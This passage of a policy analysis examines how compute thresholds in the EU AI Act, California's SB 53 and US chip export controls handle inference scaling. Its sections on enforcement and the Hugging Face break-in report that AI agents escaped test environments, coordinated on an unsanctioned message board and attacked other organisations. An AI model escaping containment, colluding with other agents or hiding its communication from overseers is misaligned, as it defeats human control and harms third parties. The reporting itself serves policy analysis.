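The model with private proofs exceeds the threshold only because the compute used to generate the discarded proofs counts. If the developer could exclude that compute, the total would be about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Publishing the proofs would also keep the model below it, but few companies would give competitors six trillion tokens of useful data to avoid some safety tests.

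Compute used to answer users does not count toward the official training total, even when it equals the compute used for the entire pre-training run, and no matter how much the results improve with longer reasoning.

In practice the line is less sharp than the table suggests. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25. Developers can work from the model's design, using the 6ND formula for some models, or from the hardware:

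- compute = number of chips × seconds of use × maximum FLOP/s × share of the maximum achieved

The last figure is usually much lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so a developer that used the pre-training figure for both could overestimate its compute several times over.

### When somebody else changes the model

The Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original training compute instead compares its modification with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24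 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

A third of the example model's original training compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If another company put the model through the reinforcement learning in the first row of the table, the total compute behind the new version would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. But that company would have used compute equal to only 22 per cent of the original, so it would not become the provider. The original developer would not have to report the change either, because it is responsible only for work done by it or on its behalf. So the training apparently would not trigger notification, although it would if the original developer did it.

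The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could decide a particular case differently. It also expects few modifications to reach that level at present. Reasoning training can change a model substantially with far less compute. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 added only 1 to 3 per cent to the training compute. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but another company could do the same to an open-weight model and remain far below a third. A company that only runs somebody else's model for longer has not modified it.

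### Inference budgets in the Code of Practice

The Act requires systemic-risk models to be evaluated but does not specify a testing method. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, provides the details. Signing the code is voluntary. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in another way, and can expect more requests for information.

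Measure 3.2 of the code's safety and security chapter, together with Appendix 3, requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, so that tests do not understate its abilities. The appendix lists adapting test-time compute as one way to do this, along with better tools and fine-tuning. Where misuse is a concern, the effort put into this should match what realistic attackers could manage. Testers must also have enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs.

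The code therefore already covers the problem of small budgets that AISI found in its hacking tests. It does not specify a number of tokens or require testing at the largest budget a customer can buy, as Piochi proposed. A developer could defend a small budget by assuming that attackers have little money, but that would be hard to justify for hacking, where even long attempts are cheap. A flexible standard lets the expected budget rise as the field learns more. But to enforce it, the Commission needs people who can tell when a budget is too small, and it warned in the guidelines that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods.

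A reasoning model below the threshold gets none of this testing unless the Commission designates it or the developer volunteers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its main enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, including o1, o3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

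The power to evaluate models is the most useful one for governing inference-time compute, because officials could test a model with more of it than the developer had used. Staffing may limit how often they do so. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

The first test of these powers concerns what AI agents did before any customer was involved. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Uuk (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*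 that officials asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. They also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

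Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If testing falls under that exclusion, a company could run thousands of agents on an unreleased model without the Act applying. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exclusion by treating the incidents as failures to assess risk properly during internal research.

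The guidelines give the Commission some support. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, and they require developers who expect to cross the threshold to give notice before training ends. Regulators therefore have somewhat more visibility into unreleased models than Ord feared. The guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company whose unreleased model maintains the software behind its chatbot might therefore be covered. A company that uses the model only to develop its successor has a stronger claim to the research exclusion, even though that could be the more dangerous use. Since the guidelines cannot override the Act, the courts may have to decide how far the research exclusion extends.

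### Raising the threshold or using other criteria

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online version of the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. The same article lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, in response to technological changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Inference scaling seems to qualify too, so the Commission could add a test score at a stated inference budget without a new law.

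Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The expected increase comes from growing training budgets, not from inference at deployment.

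LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. It was unclear whether the criteria would have to wait until after 2026. These criteria are the part of the law best suited to covering a model that becomes dangerous through extra inference.

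The Commission also does not appear to have publicly designated any model because of its capabilities, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires. So the EU probably has the legal means to deal with inference scaling, but there is little sign that it has used them this way. Better inspection of developers' figures would help with inference done during training. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups and their supporters point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

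A higher threshold would make designation more important. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, based on what Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said about their training compute. The most capable of the models no longer covered would still meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. But Anthropic would no longer have to notify the Commission because of their training compute, and officials would have to identify them by their capabilities.

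## California's SB 53 and the models it did not cover

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Its compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times higher than the EU's, and by the end of 2026 some of the most capable models in the world had probably been trained below it. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the state said that the law did not require OpenAI to report it. The reason is probably a part of the law other than the compute threshold.

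### What California counts

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training. California's broader count seems to include the inference done during reinforcement learning.

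To reach California's threshold, the hundred-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need about 91 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, six times the number used in its pre-training.

SB 53 is much less detailed than the European Commission's guidelines. Its definition does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from, so a developer could probably leave both out of its total. Inference at deployment does not count because it is not training.

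A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. Because the definition refers to compute the company itself uses, a firm that downloads someone else's frontier model and adds a little reinforcement learning apparently takes on no duties.

All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models in-house. This last duty covers unreleased models, over which the EU's powers are most uncertain.

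A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue, from AI or any other source, in the previous calendar year. A small AI lab that belongs to a big corporation therefore counts as large. Money from investors is not revenue, so an independent lab that has raised billions but sells nothing does not count as large.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 inspired the other two.

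### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment during an internal hacking test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models were involved, that OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

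The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises only four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
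- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The break-in fits that description well, but there are no reports that it killed or injured anyone or caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage.

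The item about deception is the closest match, because the agents were coordinating in a way that OpenAI had not authorised. But the state would have had to show both that the agents were deceiving OpenAI and that their behaviour materially raised the risk of a disaster of that size. That would be hard to show for a break-in at one company, which seems the most likely reason the reporting duty did not apply.

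The size of the training run could have been a second obstacle, because the duty to report covers only frontier models. For smaller models, the law only encourages developers to report. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Outsiders cannot check this for OpenAI's two models, because leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. Even if McCandlish is right, a lower compute threshold would not have been enough. If a model trained with 10^27 FLOP had carried out the same break-in, OpenAI would still have had to report it only if the incident met one of the four definitions.

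Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not have helped either. If each of the 1,200 agents had processed 50 million tokens, the budget AISI allowed for a hacking attempt, on a model with 100 billion parameters, together they would have used 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/8,000 of California's threshold. A group of agents can therefore cause a serious incident while adding very little to a model's total compute.

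### Proposals to widen the reporting duty

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen it. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify, without anyone having to establish deaths or financial losses. But the request concerned frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could do the same thing without triggering the duty unless California also changed the compute threshold.

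Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Those requirements might have made the break-in less likely. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26, so it would have had much the same difficulty with capable models below it.

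In September Newsom ordered state agencies to work out stronger rules, and in November the state published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of leaving companies to write their own.
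- Independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement.

None of these recommendations would change the compute threshold. Independent testing during development may be the most useful one for incidents like the July break-in, because it does not depend on the company noticing a problem and deciding it is serious enough to report. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but Moses points out that neither requires developers to have their models audited.

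If lawmakers set standards for literally "all" AI companies, they would not need a threshold, but they would place duties on small firms that SB 53 deliberately spared. They will probably want to exempt some developers, and will then have to decide again which ones. New California laws usually take effect the following January, so any change could be a year away unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

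### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took considerably less. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training runs. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is therefore close to the total that developers calculate under SB 53.

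In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, but the law still does not cover its other models, because the framework, the public risk summaries and the incident reports all concern a company's frontier models. If Anthropic released a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP that was better than a competitor's model trained with 2 × 10^26, only the competitor's would count as a frontier model.

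Nesov's estimates show how hard it is to judge these runs from outside. He had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after McCandlish's statement he halved his estimate of the computing resources behind them. Part of the difficulty is the number format. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, which chips process at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones. SB 53 does not distinguish between the two, so a company could run the same chips for the same time and at least double its official total by using the less precise format.

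McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He thinks the main cause of this progress is cheaper training, which Heim identified in 2023 as one way compute governance could fail.

Inference may have contributed too. Inference done during reinforcement learning cannot explain the low total, which already includes it, but the total may omit inference by a larger model that helped train a smaller one. Nesov speculates that one of the Opus models learned partly from Mythos 5. If it did, and if McCandlish's figure for that Opus model leaves out the compute used to train Mythos 5, then some of the Opus model's ability came from a much larger training run than the figure reflects.

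The total excludes inference at deployment, which could make a significant difference. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much inference compute has about the same effect as using five times as much training compute. On suitable tasks, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could then match one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by using ten times as many tokens.

Inference scaling can help explain why a model trained with 10^26 FLOP does so much more in 2026 than anyone would have expected when the US government chose that figure in 2023. But Anthropic's competitors also train their models to reason at length, so inference scaling is a poor explanation for how Anthropic reached the frontier with less training compute than outsiders had assumed, unless Claude uses many more tokens per task than competing models.

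"Better algorithms" and "more inference" also overlap. A new reinforcement learning method that teaches a model to reason for longer is a better algorithm, but it helps only when the model is given the inference compute to do so. R1-Zero's large gain on the mathematics exam, which took a few per cent more training compute, could be counted as either.

Better data could separate some of these causes. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pre-training loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. If Anthropic published each model's loss and training compute, outsiders could see how much more efficient its pre-training had become. They could then test the finished models with several token budgets to see how much the scores depended on long reasoning. Nobody outside the company can do this yet, because McCandlish gave only an upper limit for a group of unnamed models.

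### Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold

Anthropic proposes lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the figure the EU uses. When it supported SB 53, the company called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, set out a stronger policy. It described transparency laws as all that had seemed possible until then, but no longer enough. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

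In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he argued that rich companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones, so the rule could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also said that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later McCandlish's statement made that comparison look doubtful, at least for most of Anthropic's models.

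Sacks is right that a start-up could afford 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate. But his objection depends on whether crossing that threshold is enough to bring a company under the rules. McCandlish describes 10^25 as a threshold for large developers' models, which suggests that a small company would be exempt. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), another Chinese report, instead describes the rules as covering companies that pass 10^25 FLOP *or* have more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

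The table applies both versions to four invented companies. "Large" here means a company exceeds either of those dollar figures. The last column shows the result if only company size mattered.

| Company | SB 53's full duties | 10^25 FLOP and large | 10^25 FLOP or large | Large, whatever its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes | No |
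| Major AI company whose best model took 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI lab with no revenue, $2 billion in research spending and a model at 2 × 10^26 | No (basic duties only) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank with $20 billion in revenue, none of it from AI, and a model at 10^23 | No | No | No | No |

If a company has to meet both conditions, most of Sacks's objection no longer applies, though a successful start-up would come under the rules as it grew. If meeting either one is enough, his objection about the start-up is a good one. Either way, the lower threshold would cover the major AI company in the second row, whose best model SB 53 does not cover.

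A FLOP threshold can protect small developers. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A start-up that trains a model with 10^23 FLOP knows immediately that it is exempt, but if the law instead covered any model with dangerous capabilities, it might have to pay for tests to find out whether it was covered. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

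Other critics thought Anthropic's draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as responding that the draft's risk threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz argued that people who found that threshold too high now had a real example in Hugging Face.

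Anthropic had therefore proposed lowering the compute threshold tenfold while copying California's standard for how much harm is catastrophic. That standard is probably why SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Cimino also said a common federal standard made sense for incident reporting. If Congress overrode state reporting rules, California might be unable to adopt the wider definition that OpenAI had asked for.

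### Attaching duties to companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more basic change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply duties to the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of to individual models, and would choose those companies by a measure such as spending on AI research and development. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

Regulating companies as a whole suits inference better than a training threshold does. A covered company would have to manage the risks from everything it did, including a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a model it had never released, and a thousand agents running in a test. Nobody would have to convert a longer chain of thought into an equivalent amount of training compute. SB 53 partly takes this approach through its revenue test and its reports on internal use, but its duties begin only once a company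 sets out to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Spending has weaknesses of its own as a measure. Regulators cannot tell from a company's spending which of its models need the most testing, so they would still need another way to choose, and training compute might be the easiest. A spending threshold also misses small companies that build capable models with little money. DeepSeek's main pre-training run for V3 would have cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, although the company's total research spending was certainly higher. If better algorithms keep reducing the cost of producing the same ability, a fixed dollar threshold will go out of date for the same reason as a fixed FLOP threshold.

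By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but is harder for outsiders to verify, as Nesov's estimates show. A measure that included inference at deployment would do worse on all three, because it would depend on how people used the model after its release. The department therefore has more reason to recommend a lower FLOP threshold or a test based on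 company spending than to count inference.

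## Nvidia's H20 and export controls on chips suited to inference

Export controls restrict chips instead of models, but the US officials who wrote them were also thinking mainly about training. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China based on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It does arithmetic far more slowly than the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, but reads its memory faster. This makes it poorly suited to training but well suited to generating the long answers that reasoning models write.

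### How the 2023 rule scored chips

The first US controls on AI chips, from October 2022, covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections to China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the government then stopped using connection speed as a criterion. The new criteria were a chip's total performance, its performance density, and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres.

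The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the details. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, calls its main measure total processing performance, or TPP:

- TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers (in bits)

A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, in which case it scores 4,800 either way. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts. The rule uses the chip's ordinary speed, not the doubled speed that chip makers often advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

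The second measure divides TPP by the area of the chip's silicon:

- performance density = TPP ÷ area in square millimetres

The bureau added it because Chinese companies could otherwise have bought larger numbers of small chips that were just as powerful in combination. For data-centre chips, the two measures work together like this:

| TPP | Density at which controls apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
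| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

The bureau would normally refuse a licence for China. Exporters of the weaker data-centre chips could instead notify the government and wait 25 days to see whether it objected.

The rule mentions China's deployment of AI models as well as their development, and cites faster military decisions as one danger. But the bureau chose the limits to catch chips useful for training, and neither limit depends on how fast a chip can read its memory.

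The H20 does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. To escape the controls, it also needed a density below 3.2, which at that TPP meant more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia used the same design as the H100, in effect with most of the arithmetic switched off. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so the H20's density is about 2.9.

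Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's datasheets for the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory (Nvidia, 2023). The H20's official datasheet is harder to find. When a would-be buyer asked for it on Nvidia's forum (12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*), the reply was to try the sales team. The H20's figures therefore come from the trade press: TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*.

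| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Connections to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second, measured here in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, but the H20 has a fifth more memory and about a fifth more bandwidth.

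The H20 can still train models. Replacing the 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips) that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 13,700 H20s, assuming both chips ran at the same share of their maximum speed. They would have been expensive, but several Chinese companies could have afforded them.

### Why writing tokens depends on memory

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, so that the whole model fills 70 gigabytes. To write an answer for one user, an H20 has to repeat three steps:

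1. Read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes 17.5 milliseconds at 4.0 terabytes a second.
2. Do about two operations for each parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 in all, which takes roughly half a millisecond at full speed.
3. Add the new token to the text and start again, because the next token depends on this one.

The arithmetic units spend about 97 per cent of the time waiting for data. Making them faster would hardly help, so the maximum speed for one user is

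- tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

This gives about 57 tokens a second on an H20 and 48 on an H100, even though the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

Reading a prompt is different because all of its tokens already exist, so the chip can load the parameters once and use them on thousands of tokens together. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, which take at least 4.7 seconds on an H20 and 0.7 seconds on an H100. Loading the parameters takes about a fiftieth of a second on either chip. Pre-training is also limited by the speed of the chips' arithmetic, because the text already exists and the chips process it in large batches.

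Companies rarely run a chip for one user at a time. Once a chip has loaded the model's parameters, it can use them to write the next token for many users at once, which adds arithmetic but no further loading. An H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, when it is writing 2,100 tokens a second in total. An H100 reaches its limit at about 295 users and 14,100 tokens a second. For a service with huge numbers of short chats, an H100 can write almost seven times as many tokens a second as an H20.

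Long texts remove much of that advantage. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results about the earlier text (the key-value cache) and rereads them for every new token. Different users' conversations cannot share these results. In Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes up about 0.16 megabytes per token at 8 bits per value, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 gigabytes. Memory then limits how many users the chip can serve at once, and the chip spends more of its time reading the cache.

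The next table applies this to eight-chip servers, each running the 70-gigabyte model with as many conversations as it can usefully handle. The figures are upper limits on the tokens each server can generate per second.

| Length of each conversation | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 17,000 | 113,000 | 113,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 17,000 | 15,000 | 22,000 |

The calculation leaves out the arithmetic needed to consult earlier text. Including it would lower the H20's figure by about a sixth at 10,000 tokens, making it roughly equal to the H100's. Some newer models, including DeepSeek's, store much less data per token, which favours the H100. But reasoning models and agents produce long texts, so the spread of inference scaling has made the H20 more valuable than its TPP suggests.

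A company can also divide the work, processing prompts on chips with fast arithmetic and generating answers on chips with fast memory. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, announced two versions of its Ascend 950 for this purpose in September 2025. The version for processing prompts has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes a second for the version that handles generating answers and training.

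### Controls on memory, then on the H20

The US began to control exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and it gives the H20 and the H100 their memory bandwidth. The rule covered stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included all the HBM then in production. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

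Under the rule, Huawei could no longer legally buy HBM for its own chips. But the rule exempted memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies the H20, a finished inference chip with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

That changed in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government had restricted chips based on the features that made the H20 good at inference, but the reason it gave was that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

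The policy lasted three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, a reversal that Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes as quiet. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned the deal because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation implementing the arrangement.

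By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. At the end of July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including ways to track or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any such feature. Officials then pressed Chinese companies to avoid the H20, and the orders Nvidia had hoped for did not arrive.

### The opening to the H200

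In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's full arithmetic performance and more bandwidth than the H20, so it is better for both training and inference. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits. The government now limited bandwidth as well as arithmetic, but it set the limits high enough to include a much stronger chip than the H20, which it had stopped in April 2025.

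The US government also takes a share through a tariff. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, and the US charges 25 per cent when the chips enter the country on their way to China.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Records released by a House committee list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the bureau approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't reliably show how many chips China received.

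In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by then it was already too late for Nvidia to win the market back from Chinese chip makers.

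The Chinese government was now the main obstacle to sales in China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

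In early December 2026, the US allowed sales of the H200 under licence, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it and Beijing was holding back most of the chips already sent.

### The arguments over selling inference chips

In July 2025 a group of security specialists and former officials wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to oppose H20 sales to China. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 was a powerful chip for inference, that inference was behind the recent progress of reasoning models, and that China's armed forces would benefit. They also feared that production for China would take scarce memory and manufacturing capacity away from American customers.

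Their argument depends on how much a country gains from being able to run more AI, in addition to what it gains from having a better model. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the inference compute, that country can run ten times as many agents or let each work much longer. This applies to hacking and military planning as well as business. Heim and Koessler said little about this in their case for monitoring training runs.

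Supporters of export controls can also point to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts token by token, a task that depends on memory bandwidth. A developer could use thousands of H20s to generate the attempts and a smaller number of stronger chips to update the model. The H20s would then speed up training despite their slow arithmetic.

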